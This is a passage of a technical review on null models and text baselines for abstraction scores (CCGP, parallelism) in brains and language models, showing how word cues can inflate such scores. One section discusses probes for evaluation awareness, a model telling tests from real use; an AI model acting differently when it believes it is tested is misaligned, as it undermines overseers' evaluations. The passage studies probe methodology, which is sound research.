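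### What shuffling does to the parallelism score

A label shuffle is a much better test for PS than for CCGP, because it provides a geometric null only for PS. Each shuffled centroid is the average of T randomly chosen sentences, so it differs from the overall mean by a small random vector, whose covariance is about 1/T times that of all the sentences together. CCGP depends on how large these vectors are compared with the noise, and they are tiny. PS scales every coding direction to length 1, so their size doesn't affect it. The shuffled PS is therefore the PS of random points that spread across directions in the same way as the sentences do.

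It has one weakness, which is that the covariance of all sentences includes the differences between the conditions. Suppose eight centroids form a perfect box with equal sides, and the noise is as large as the signal (L = R) but spreads over thousands of directions. Half the total variance then lies along the three directions of the box, and the effective dimension is

D_eff = (1 + 1)² / (3 × (1/3)²) = 12

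The formulas for eight random points then give a mean plus two standard deviations of about 0.33. Without the box, this value would be close to zero, so the structure being tested widens the chance range it is compared against.

Bernardi and colleagues instead shuffle the condition labels across trials separately for each neuron, which preserves each neuron's distribution of firing rates but destroys the correlations between neurons. They lost little information this way because they knew little about these correlations, but in a language model all of them can be measured. Removing the correlations raises the effective dimension to the participation ratio of the variances of the individual coordinates. If these variances are similar, the effective dimension is nearly the full width of the layer, even when a few directions that combine many coordinates carry most of the variance. The chance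 range for PS is then much too narrow.

### Moving the conditions to random places

The geometric null of Bernardi and colleagues keeps the conditions distinct and randomizes only where they lie. For CCGP it has four steps:

1. Draw eight new centroids from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction (an isotropic Gaussian).
2. Rescale them all by one factor, so that the total variance between centroids is the same as in the data.
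3. Move each condition's cloud of trials to its new centroid.
4. Permute the axes of each cloud around its centroid, with a different random permutation for each condition.

The rescaling matters because the width of the CCGP range depends on R/L, the size of the signal relative to the noise. If L = R in the data but the centroids were drawn five times too close together, the range for four conditions and all splits would be less than a third as wide as it should be.

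The last two steps give the simulated data realistic noise. If the noise clouds were identical and perfectly round, training on the trials would be equivalent to training on the centroids alone. Real clouds are elongated, which can tilt the decision boundary. Permuting the axes turns each cloud in a new direction without changing its shape.

A score outside this range rejects the hypothesis that the centroids are a random isotropic arrangement with the same signal variance and similarly shaped noise. Bernardi and colleagues computed both the shuffle and the geometric null and plotted the wider range, to be conservative. The wider range came from the geometric null for CCGP and from the shuffle for PS. This difference makes sense because shuffling collapses the centroids for CCGP, whereas both nulls give random directions for PS.

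They set their ranges at two standard deviations on either side of chance. This rule fails with four conditions and little noise. For points on a sphere and all splits, the upper limit is 0.5 + 2 × 0.27 = 1.04, which no accuracy can exceed. Comparing a score with the percentiles of the simulated scores is safer.

### A network with a known answer

Bernardi and colleagues also tried the method on a small network whose abstract variables they had chosen. They trained it on images of handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether the digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units each. Each digit served as one condition, so there were again 35 dichotomies, and the network had learned to report two of them. The images have no structure that favours either of those two, apart from accidental resemblances, such as between ones and sevens.

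In the second hidden layer, a linear classifier could decode all 35 dichotomies, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only parity and magnitude had a CCGP outside the range of the geometric null, and they also had the two highest PS values. A label shuffle would have been far less selective, because its null distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.006 with 8,011 test images. Any dichotomy with a CCGP above roughly 0.51 would have counted as abstract.

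This is good evidence that the geometric null can detect variables that training has made abstract. It is weaker evidence about false positives, because the 33 untrained dichotomies come from the same eight centroids as the two trained ones.

### Why the other dichotomies are not a null distribution

Bernardi and colleagues warn against treating the comparison of tense with the other 34 dichotomies as a permutation test, although it resembles one in that it amounts to exchanging labels between whole conditions. The dichotomies overlap, and all of them are computed on the same geometry.

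A similar constraint to the one on the three dichotomies of four conditions applies here. With three training conditions per side, swapping the two held-out conditions gives another balanced dichotomy with the same boundary but the opposite correct answers, so the two accuracies add up to 1. The 35 × 16 = 560 splits form 280 such pairs, so the average CCGP over all 35 dichotomies is again exactly 0.5.

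In a perfect box where tense, number and negation all score 1, the other 32 dichotomies therefore average (17.5 − 3)/32 = 0.45. If parity and magnitude both scored 1 in the digit network, the other 33 would average 0.47. This arithmetic partly explains why few of the other dichotomies came out as abstract.

Ranking a dichotomy among the 35 also penalizes layers that represent several variables well. The top-ranked dichotomy gets a p-value of 1/35 = 0.029, but if three variables are equally abstract, the one that happens to rank third gets 3/35 = 0.086. Plotting all 35 scores still helps show which variables stand out, and Bernardi and colleagues use them this way.

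### Permuting the dimensions within each condition

Both Fascianelli and colleagues and Zeng and Wang use a simpler geometric null that draws no new centroids. They reorder the coordinates of all activations within a condition using the same random permutation, with a different permutation for each condition. Fascianelli and colleagues generate 100 such data sets to find the chance range of CCGP. Zeng and Wang apply the procedure to both CCGP and PS.

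The permutation preserves each condition's internal structure exactly, including the length of its centroid and the distances between its trials, and changes only the relation between conditions. It preserves the statistics of the dimensions only as a set, although Zeng and Wang describe it as preserving those of each dimension. A dimension with large values in one condition may receive small ones after the permutation.

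If two vectors each have K coordinates that average zero, randomly permuting the coordinates of one gives a cosine with mean 0 and variance 1/(K − 1), however unequal the coordinates are. This standard result means that the chance range for PS is about as narrow as for points spread evenly over K dimensions.

Zeng and Wang can first reduce K with principal component analysis, which replaces the original coordinates with uncorrelated ones, ordered by variance. They keep enough components to cover 95% of the variance. This helps, but the remaining components still have very unequal variances, which the permutation evens out. Suppose 50 components remain, with an effective dimension of 5. For eight conditions, the mean plus two standard deviations is about 0.16 after permutation, but about 0.51 for random points that keep the unequal variances. A PS of 0.4 would therefore pass the permutation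 test but fall below the threshold for random points with unequal variances.

For CCGP, permutation can cause the opposite error. Activations often have a large average vector that all conditions share. Using a different permutation for each condition scrambles this vector differently, which moves apart conditions that were close together. Suppose the scrambled part of the average vector is ten times as long as R, and L = 5R. The permuted conditions then lie about 10R from their common mean, so relative to the signal, the noise falls from five times as large to half as large. For four conditions and all splits, the standard deviation of CCGP rises from 0.05 to somewhere between 0.17 and 0.27, and a researcher could easily miss a real effect. Subtracting the average vector before permuting prevents this, and principal component analysis normally includes this step.

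### When the null uses too many directions

The isotropic null and the permutation null are both flawed because they spread the conditions evenly over all available coordinates, while real activations concentrate in far fewer directions. For example, eight conditions might have a PS of 0.15 in a layer with 4,096 coordinates and an effective dimension of 20. For isotropic points, the standard deviation of PS is 0.006, so 0.15 is more than 20 standard deviations above the mean. For random points that follow the spread of real activations, the mean can be as high as 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.09, so 0.15 is an ordinary value.

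CCGP is less sensitive to this, but it is not immune when the noise spreads differently from the centroids. Suppose random centroids vary over D_s effective dimensions, the noise is even over D_n dimensions that include them, and the classifier's weights follow the line between the training centroids. A third centroid then lies about R/√D_s from the boundary, and the noise across the boundary is L/√D_n. The accuracy of one comparison becomes

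accuracy = Φ(z · (R/L) · √(D_n/D_s))

With D_s = 20, D_n = 500 and L = 5R, the square root is 5, so the conditions behave as if L equaled R. For four conditions and all splits, the standard deviation of CCGP is 0.17, compared with 0.05 under the isotropic null.

The same flaw has the opposite effect on claims of orthogonality. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed et al., 2016) compared the activity of monkeys' neurons while the animals prepared to reach for a target and while they moved. The two kinds of activity occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces (sets of directions). Because random subspaces of a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal too, the team estimated the neurons' covariance over the whole task and drew 10,000 random subspaces that followed it. For each, they computed an alignment index, which is the variance of one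 period's activity that falls within ten directions fitted to the other period, divided by the most that any ten directions could capture. In both monkeys, the real index was lower than the random ones.

Chericoni and colleagues used this method on their hippocampal data. The alignment index between the avatar and the chosen prey was 0.15, lower than for covariance-matched random subspaces, so they concluded that the two representations are more orthogonal than chance. An isotropic null would have made 0.15 look like strong alignment, because ten random directions among 726 neurons capture on average 10/726 = 1.4% of the variance, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02.

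### Matching the covariance

A covariance-matched null for CCGP and PS replaces the isotropic Gaussian with one that has the covariance C of real activations. To build it, one draws eight vectors of independent standard normal numbers, multiplies each by C^(1/2), rescales them to match the observed variance between centroids, and centers the noise clouds on the resulting points. The clouds keep their orientation this time, because if their axes were permuted, the noise would no longer match the directions in which the layer varies.

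The covariance, like the effective dimension, should not come from the eight centroids themselves. For n random activations, the effective dimension estimated from the sample is roughly

1/D_est = 1/D_eff + 1/n

Centering eight centroids on their own mean leaves seven degrees of freedom, so n = 7. If the true effective dimension is 100, the estimate from these centroids is about 6.5. This raises the chance threshold for PS (the null mean plus two standard deviations) from 0.11 to about 0.45, so a genuine PS of 0.3 looks like chance.

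The problem is worse when the geometry really is factorized, because the null has the same covariance as the data. The covariance of a perfect square has only two non-zero eigenvalues, which are equal, so the null consists of four random points in a plane. The angle between two random directions in a plane is equally likely to take any value, and their cosine exceeds 0.95 with a probability of 10%. PS takes the better of two pairings, which raises the probability to as much as 20%, so even a PS of 0.95 would not be significant.

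Estimating the effective dimension from separate text solves this problem. With 5,000 sentences from outside the experiment, the estimate is 98 when the true value is 100. These sentences should resemble the experimental ones in length and style, and their activations should come from the same layer and token position. Tense and number will vary in this text too, but only as two sources of variation among many.

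Neuroscientists also use a more general method, developed by Elsayed and Cunningham, that can match several covariances at once. It generates artificial data sets, called surrogates, from the least structured distribution with the required means and covariances. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* uses this method to test whether rotating patterns of neural activity are surprising, given how smoothly the activity varies over time, across neurons and across words. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes three versions, which match the covariance over time alone, over time and neural dimensions, or over time, dimensions and stimuli.

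The third version would be a mistake for CCGP or PS. The covariance across stimuli (here, conditions) consists of the dot products between the centroids. Those dot products determine every distance and angle between the centroids, so the surrogates would tend to reproduce the parallelism that the researcher wants to test. A null model for abstraction should match the covariance across dimensions and leave the covariance across conditions unconstrained.

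One can also whiten the activations with the covariance from separate text, as Park and colleagues whitened unembeddings with the covariance of the vocabulary. After whitening, the isotropic null is correct. But whitening changes the angles between coding directions, so the resulting PS describes a different geometry from the layer's. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the activations hardly vary.

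### Testing whether the geometry is a perfect box

Bernardi and colleagues used the factorized null to test a different claim, that context, value and action formed a perfectly factorized geometry. They placed eight centroids at the corners of a box, rotated the box at random, and adjusted its side lengths until the simulated CCGP values matched the recorded ones. They then drew 10,000 noisy trials per condition and computed the shattering dimensionality (the average decoding accuracy).

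A perfect box limits this average because, even without noise, a flat boundary can separate only 7 of the 35 dichotomies: the three variables themselves, and the four that group a corner and its three neighbours against the opposite corner and its neighbours. The recorded shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three brain areas before the image appeared, and 0.88 or 0.89 afterwards. In every area and both periods, it was higher than in any of 100 simulated boxes, by more than ten times the standard deviation of the simulations. The recorded geometry was therefore not a perfect box, although some of its variables were abstract.

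In a language model, this null is very easy to reject, and rejecting it reveals little about the size of the departure. Suppose the corners of a square lie at a distance R from its centre, in a layer with 4,096 dimensions and even noise with L = 5R (0.08R along any one direction). Raising two opposite corners out of the plane by 0.1R and lowering the other two by the same amount lets a classifier decode the XOR with about 90% accuracy, which is impossible on a flat square. Yet PS for tense and number is still 0.96, and CCGP with matched splits is almost exactly 1.

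## How can the words in a prompt produce a high score?

A perfect score does not require a trained network. If every word has a random vector and each sentence is represented by the sum of its words' vectors, the sums can have a PS and a CCGP of 1 for any variable that a word marks. No geometric null can detect this confound, because the sums do form a regular arrangement.

### Four sentences made of random vectors

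The sentences "The door is now open", "The door is not open", "The soup is now hot" and "The soup is not hot" cover two topics, each with and without negation. Suppose each word gets a random vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and a sentence's activation is the sum of its word vectors. Let k be the sum for "the" and "is", d the sum for "door" and "open", and s the sum for "soup" and "hot".

| | Affirmative | Negated |
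| --- | --- | --- |
| Door | k + d + now | k + d + not |
| Soup | k + s + now | k + s + not |

Subtracting along either row leaves the same vector, "not" minus "now", because everything else cancels. The cosine between the two coding directions is therefore exactly 1, and so is PS for negation. Subtracting down either column gives s − d, so PS for topic is also 1.

CCGP also requires the two shifts to be close to orthogonal, and random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are. The four sums form a rectangle with sides of √2 for negation and 2 for topic, so CCGP with matched splits is 1 for both variables. (With all splits, negation scores only 0.5, because it is the shorter side.)

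The same holds for longer and more varied sentences. If the activation is w(v) + r, where v is the value of the variable and r comes from the rest of the sentence, then the centroid of a condition is w(v) plus the average of r. As long as the same sentence frames occur with both values, every coding direction is w(1) − w(0). This doesn't depend on what the cue words mean, so two nonsense words would give the same result as "not" and "now".

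Variation in the rest of the sentence barely affects the classifier's accuracy. If ten other words change at random from one sentence to the next, they typically move the activation by √10/64 ≈ 0.05 along the line from "now" to "not", while each centroid lies 0.71 from the boundary. Even if the word vectors had an effective dimension of only 100, the typical movement would be 0.32, and a classifier would still get about 99% of the sentences right.

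The cue can also be an added word instead of a replacement. "The door is not open" adds "not" to "The door is open". If the network averages word vectors instead of adding them, the extra word reduces the weight of the others, and the coding direction becomes "not" minus the average of the four original words. For the door and soup sentences, which share "the" and "is", the cosine between the coding directions is then (1 + 1/8)/(1 + 1/4) = 0.9.

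The transformer architecture favours such sums. Each layer adds an attention update and a feed-forward update to the vector it receives (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*), so the embedding of a cue word remains a term in the sum at its own position. Attention also gives later tokens weighted averages of transformed vectors from earlier tokens, including the cue word's. If the attention weights depend little on the words, the last token receives roughly a sum of word vectors.

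Measurements suggest that representations are roughly additive. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found that in embedding models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" represents "red ball" almost as well as the vector for "red-colored ball". In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used 2,458 sentences annotated with concepts such as location and genre. They fitted one vector per concept and predicted the average embedding of each combination of concepts from the other combinations. In the sentence-embedding model SBERT, additivity grew with depth but declined at the top layer. Guo and colleagues point out that a sum cannot capture sarcasm or idioms such as "hot dog". Real activations should therefore fall somewhat short of a PS of 1.

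### Why a geometric null does not help

A PS of 1 lies outside the chance ranges derived above, even in ten dimensions. Rejecting the null is correct because the centroids form a rectangle. Matching the covariance only changes the width of the chance range. A comparison with a perfect box would also confirm that the geometry is factorized.

It is a mistake to conclude from a regular geometry that the network has abstracted the variable, because the regularity was already in the text, where both negated sentences contain "not". All the null models described above rearrange activations, so they cannot distinguish structure already in the text from structure the network computed. To distinguish them, a researcher has to compute the same score on the text itself or change the wording between the training and test conditions.

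However, a single cue word cannot explain every high score. Suppose the sentences are "The door is now open", "The door is now closed", "The door is not open" and "The door is not closed", and the variable is whether the door is open. The door is open in the first and last sentences, so the variable is the XOR of two word choices, now/not and open/closed. If each sentence is represented by the sum of its word vectors, the variable's PS is −1. A high score therefore requires processing that combines the words in some other way.

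### How each kind of cue enters an activation

The simplest surface cue is one word that appears in every prompt on one side of the dichotomy. In a clear example from Zeng and Wang, the prompts record a game. Each line has a nonsense word such as "baf" or "teq", followed by a response (left or right) and a reward. A hidden context determines which response is correct, and all the correct responses reverse when it switches. Zeng and Wang tested how well the activations, once the current nonsense word was in the prompt, distinguished it from another one across the two contexts. CCGP was 0.99 and PS about 0.96. The words have no meaning for a model to abstract, and lower layers already showed the pattern, as one would expect if the scores came from the word itself.

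Cue words that differ between prompts can also raise the score if they are related. One past-tense prompt may contain "yesterday" and another "last week", while the present-tense prompts contain "today" and "now". Suppose each cue has a vector of length 1, two cues from the same side have cosine ρ, and cues from opposite sides are orthogonal. The two coding directions have dot product 2ρ and length √2 each, so their cosine, which is the PS, equals ρ. CCGP is even more sensitive to this similarity. With ρ = 0.1 and ten other words varying as before, a classifier trained on one pair of cues is right about 90% of the time on the other pair, although PS is only 0.1.

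A probe (a classifier trained on activations) can also reach high accuracy by memorizing word identities, according to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). Holding out conditions removes this advantage only if the memorized words are absent from the test conditions, and a cue word shared across conditions is always present in them.

Position and prompt length can have a similar effect. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) separates hidden states into a part for position and a part for context. Adding "not" to a sentence moves its last token one place along. In a model that adds a vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, this move contributes the same difference to every coding direction if the original sentences are equally long. Length can still affect the hidden states of models without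 such vectors, because each additional word changes the weight of the others in an average.

Punctuation matters because researchers usually read the activation at the last token, which is often a punctuation mark or part of a chat template. If one side's prompts end with a question mark and the other's with a full stop, the two embeddings differ at the position where the researcher measures. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) attributes a role in context memory to punctuation, so it may also carry information from the rest of the prompt. A longer template adds many shared tokens. Twenty tokens with independent random vectors shift a sum √20 ≈ 4.5 times as far as one token, so a multiple-choice layout can easily outweigh a difference in meaning.

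In a long prompt, the words that identify the context may be many lines back. No single word identifies it in Zeng and Wang's game, because both "left" and "right" are correct for some nonsense words in each context. But a pair such as "baf left", followed by a reward, occurs in only one context. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) presents evidence that early layers combine neighbouring tokens that belong together. If they also combine "baf" and "left", averaging over recent lines is enough to identify the context. A context lasts 15 to 32 trials, so most trials follow several informative lines.

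The scores fit this explanation. Before the next nonsense word appeared, CCGP for context was already near 0.90 in sessions where the model showed no sign of inferring the switch. In sessions with inference, CCGP was about 0.93, and PS was about 0.70, compared with about 0.60 in sessions without it. Zeng and Wang consider the text history a plausible source of the early context signal. The text history explains the high scores more readily than the gap between the two kinds of session, because the same procedure generated the prompts for both.

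The last kind of cue is the answer that the model is about to produce, which isn't in the prompt. Lombardo and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the next token from each layer of eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the last 21% of the layers, on average, the updates represented the winning token in a form aligned with its output vector. If the answer is "left" on one side of a dichotomy and "right" on the other, the coding directions in these layers approach the difference between the output vectors for those two words, whatever the prompt contains.

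Zeng and Wang excluded the final layer to reduce this influence, but 21% of a 32-layer model is six or seven layers. Earlier layers also contain information about the answer, since the maps ranked the eventual token first at about 20% of positions from the first layer onward. A design that crosses the answer with the variable of interest prevents the problem for that variable. In Zeng and Wang's eight conditions, for instance, each context occurs equally often with both responses, so the answer word can inflate the score for response but should not favour either context.

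### The precedent of word analogies

Researchers met the same problem with word vectors, where each word has one fixed vector. The standard test was to solve analogies by arithmetic. To complete "debug is to debugging as scream is to ...", they added the difference "debugging − debug" to "scream" and looked for the nearest word. Correct answers seemed to show that verbs differed from their "-ing" forms by a consistent direction.

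Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, compared this method with baselines that ignored the analogy. For plurals, picking the nearest neighbour of the third word gave an accuracy of 0.70. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it still gave 0.45. The usual procedure also excludes the three input words as answers. When Linzen allowed them, the answer was the third input word in 93% of cases. Much of the success on plurals thus came from the closeness of each plural to its singular rather than from a consistent direction.

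PS avoids this problem because it compares directions and ignores how close the two members of a pair are. But it still has a related one, which Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) identified in *Analogies minus analogy test*. If country names form one cluster and capitals another, any vector from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, so "Beijing − France" would be nearly as parallel to the other country-to-capital vectors as "Paris − France" is.

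They measured the average cosine between such difference vectors for 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. There were four types of relation: inflection (such as plurals), derivation (new words formed with affixes), encyclopedic facts (such as capitals) and lexical relations (such as antonyms). The table gives the results for word2vec, a widely used set of word vectors.

| | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexical |
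| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cosine, correct pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Average cosine, partners shuffled within a relation | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Average cosine, mismatched categories of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Pairing consistency (chance 0.5) | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

For encyclopedic relations, pairs from mismatched categories were more parallel than the correct pairs, while random words averaged 0.000. The encyclopedic relations would therefore have appeared highly significant against a null model built from random words. Pairing consistency is a better measure because it compares the cosines of correct pairs with those of shuffled pairs. It shows clear regularity for inflection but little for encyclopedic facts.

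The shuffled pairs correspond to the case of related cue words above, where clusters alone make the cosine equal to ρ under any pairing. Shuffling partners would therefore detect a PS that comes from clusters. It would not detect one that comes from a shared cue word, because "not" makes the correct pairs exactly parallel and the shuffled pairs less parallel. The additive example would pass this test with perfect pairing consistency.

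A high pairing consistency score also does not show that a network used a word's context. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) accepts that word vectors encode genuine regularities, though it rejects the analogy test. Fournier and colleagues also found regularities in the input embeddings of BERT and GPT-2, where pairing consistency for inflection was 0.82 and 0.65, respectively. In these models, some parallel structure for grammatical variables exists before the first layer processes anything.

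Surface features can lower a score as well as raise it. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for parallelograms such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern in the activations of Gemma-2-2b. Most candidates were far from parallel. At layer 0, the difference vectors varied mainly along a direction that tracked the difference in length between the words' last tokens. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, which distorts the shape.

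Li and colleagues then used linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions where the differences between clusters are large compared with the spread inside each cluster. The parallelograms became much more accurate after this projection removed length and other unwanted directions. But the method requires labels showing which word pairs belong to which relation, and when there are more dimensions than word pairs, it can project even random vectors into tight clusters. The improvement would be stronger evidence if it held on word pairs left out of the fit. Li and colleagues could not always find a linguistic meaning for the directions they removed.

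Length lowered the parallelism here because the length differences varied among pairs in the same relation. If every capital's name had been longer than its country's by the same amount, length would have raised the parallelism. Random variation in wording therefore makes a score conservative, but the score is inflated if the wording changes consistently with the variable.

### Probes that follow the wording

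*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activation probes detect malicious prompts. Classifiers that used only counts of words and short phrases reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, compared with more than 0.98 for the probes.

The clearest case concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Several studies trained probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. Devbunova suspected that these probes were recognizing the format of a benchmark (*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, 2026). To test this, she crossed context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or free-form) in a 2×2 design. The free-form evaluation prompts came from a dialogue dataset, and a language model produced the deployment prompts in benchmark format by rewriting users' messages as benchmark questions.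 Benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters and users' messages 113, so Devbunova also matched the lengths of the two training sets.

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained in the usual way to distinguish benchmark evaluations from free-form deployment prompts, classified 94.5% of the rewritten user messages as evaluation but none of the free-form evaluation prompts. Rewriting users' messages in an academic tone without changing the format had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe detects the template rather than the style.

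This training set is a diagonal split. If the conditions form a rectangle, a probe trained on such a split to read the weaker variable scores 0% on the test conditions. The probe here was correct on 5.5% of examples in one test condition and 0% in the other, an average of about 3%, as one would expect if format dominated the geometry.

When Devbunova trained the probe on all four conditions, it classified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as evaluation, along with all the free-form evaluation prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this as recovering a genuine context signal. However, topic or dataset style could still predict the label, because all the deployment prompts derived from one collection of user conversations and all the free-form evaluation prompts came from one dialogue dataset. The probe had also seen every condition in training, so this result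 measures ordinary decoding rather than CCGP.

Careful matching can even leave a cue word as the only difference between two prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts, matched in style, length and topic, that differ only in wording that suggests evaluation or deployment. For example, one prompt in a pair might refer explicitly to a benchmark or a test. The matching rules out length and topic as explanations for a high score, but the probe could still be detecting related cue words. Success on these pairs alone would therefore be little evidence that the model represents being tested in a way that goes beyond the words for it. The paper also tests the probe on separate datasets, so its success there does not depend on repeating the same 16 pairs.

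### Does a variable carried by words count as abstract?

Under the operational definition that Bernardi and colleagues introduced and Zeng and Wang adopted, a representation is abstract if it generalizes to held-out conditions, whatever the origin of its geometry. There is a good case for this view. A later layer receives only the activation, and a linear rule that detects negation in sentences about doors will also work for sentences about soup, whether or not the word "not" made the two directions parallel. Languages use words and endings to mark negation, tense and number, so excluding every lexical cue would exclude much of grammar. A network also doesn't have to preserve the additive structure of its input, so a high CCGP is not guaranteed.

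On the stricter view, an abstract representation must persist when the wording changes. The best argument for this view comes from the experiment for which the scores were developed, in which monkeys had no visual cue to the context. A high CCGP therefore showed that their brains represented something the current image did not supply. If a sum of random word vectors can achieve the same score, the score no longer supports that conclusion. The operational definition also ranks variables oddly. In Zeng and Wang's data, it ranks the identity of a nonsense word that has just appeared as more abstract than the hidden context, although only the context has to be inferred.

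Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, use the stricter definition, under which abstraction means keeping a relation such as "antonym" while discarding details such as the language or question format. They studied function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads that cause a model to carry out a task shown in examples. They tested seven relations in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, those from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90.

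They also looked for attention heads whose outputs grouped prompts by relation regardless of format, and called the sums of these outputs concept vectors. In all four models tested, the top five heads for concept vectors did not overlap with the top five for function vectors. The two kinds of antonym vector also had different effects when added while the model was processing the word "salty". The function vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. Concept vectors from English, French and multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, respectively.

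These results partly support the stricter view, because a researcher who tested only one format could mistake a format-bound vector for a general one. They also partly support the operational view. Function vectors had larger effects than concept vectors when the formats matched, and concept vectors were ineffective when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so requiring invariance would exclude much of what drives the model's behaviour. Although function vectors depend on format, they are not just word vectors. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced them, reports that they act partly like offsets between word meanings but that other information also contributes to their effects.

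The disagreement is largely about what one wants to infer. The operational definition is sufficient for testing whether a linear readout will work on new topics with the same wording. But a score that a sum of random word vectors can match is no evidence that a model has inferred the variable or represents its meaning. Invariance is also a matter of degree, since even Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors had an average cosine of 0.55 within the same type of format. Stating which changes a representation survives is more precise than simply calling it abstract. For example, a function vector for antonyms generalizes across word pairs but only poorly from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

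## Which baselines separate the text from what the network computes?

A researcher can find out how much of a score the wording explains by feeding the same prompts to something simpler than the trained network and computing CCGP and PS in the same way. The comparison is fair only if the conditions, splits, classifier and preprocessing are identical, because each of them affects the scores. The table lists the usual candidates, starting with the simplest.

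| Baseline | If it scores as high as the trained layer | If the trained layer scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts or random word vectors | The choice of words is enough to produce the score | Something else contributes, such as word meaning or word order |
| Pretrained static word vectors | Word meanings, simply added up, are enough | Context contributes, or this model has better word vectors |
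| The model's own embedding layer | Its own word vectors are enough | Later layers contribute |
| Same architecture, random weights | Training is unnecessary | Training contributes, perhaps only by giving related words similar vectors |
| Trained model, scrambled word order | Word order is unnecessary | Order matters, or the network copes badly with garbled text |
| Trained model, one cue removed | The score survives without that cue | The score depends partly on that cue |

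If any of the first four baselines matches the trained layer's score, the words are enough to produce that score, but the match does not prove that the layer gets its score from them.

### Baselines without a network

Word counts and random word vectors are nearly the same baseline. PS depends only on the dot products between sentence vectors, and so does CCGP with a maximum-margin classifier. With word counts, the dot product of two sentences is the number of matching word pairs. Random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions give the same number plus an error of about 1/64 for each mismatched pair. These errors are as often negative as positive and partly cancel, so the total error for two ten-word sentences, which have up to 100 mismatched pairs, is about 10/64 = 0.16.

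*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) computed text-only baselines for several well-known probes, using counts of words and short character sequences. The table shows some of the results, scored by R² (the share of the variance that the probe predicts) for places and by accuracy for the rest.

| Target | Text-only baseline | Published probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
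| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Truth, trained on statements about cities and their negations, tested on negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |

The first two results add little to what the text alone reveals. Place names in New York often contain a borough or a number, and the conversations came from role-play written to reveal the user's attributes. The two truth results are the closest to CCGP, because the probe is tested on a kind of statement that was not in its training data. In both, the text-only baseline is at chance.

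However, word counts treat any two different words as unrelated. If the training prompts contain "yesterday" and the test prompts "last week", a word-count baseline scores at chance, while vectors that make the two cues even slightly similar can transfer well. Pretrained static word vectors are therefore the right baseline here. Similar cue words are a less likely explanation for the truth results, since true and false number comparisons use much the same vocabulary and it is hard to think of a related cue that would carry over to translations.

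The strength of a text-only baseline also depends on how it is built. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes moral questions framed around rules from those framed around consequences. On questions rewritten to avoid the training templates, the probe scored 0.594, a classifier fitted to word statistics scored 0.438, and a hand-written keyword list scored 0.750. The fitted classifier could use only words from the templates, but the list could include others. The paper therefore claims only that the probe generalizes beyond the word statistics of its templates.

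Some researchers decide in advance how far a probe must outperform a text baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires probes for one moral dataset to beat a classifier based on TF-IDF (word counts weighted by how rare each word is) by at least 10 percentage points. A margin keeps tiny differences from counting, but no probe can meet this one if the baseline already scores above 90%.

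The model's own embedding layer can serve as a baseline, but before any attention, the vector at the last token represents only that token. If every prompt ends with a full stop, this baseline is at chance no matter how many cue words come earlier. Averaging the embeddings over the whole prompt solves the problem. Zeng and Wang leave out the embedding layer because it mainly reflects fixed encodings of the tokens, but that property also makes it useful as a baseline.

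### Why an untrained transformer retains the words

An untrained transformer behaves much like a word-count baseline because of the size of its random weights. Developers typically draw these weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. BERT-base has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, which it rescales so that their coordinates have a typical size of 1.

Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens and turns the scores into weights. With random weight matrices, these scores have a standard deviation of σ² × 768 = 0.31, so attention weights typically differ by a factor of about e^0.31 = 1.4. Each token therefore receives something close to a plain average of the sentence's word vectors, passed through random matrices. Such matrices roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so sentences that were similar before stay similar.

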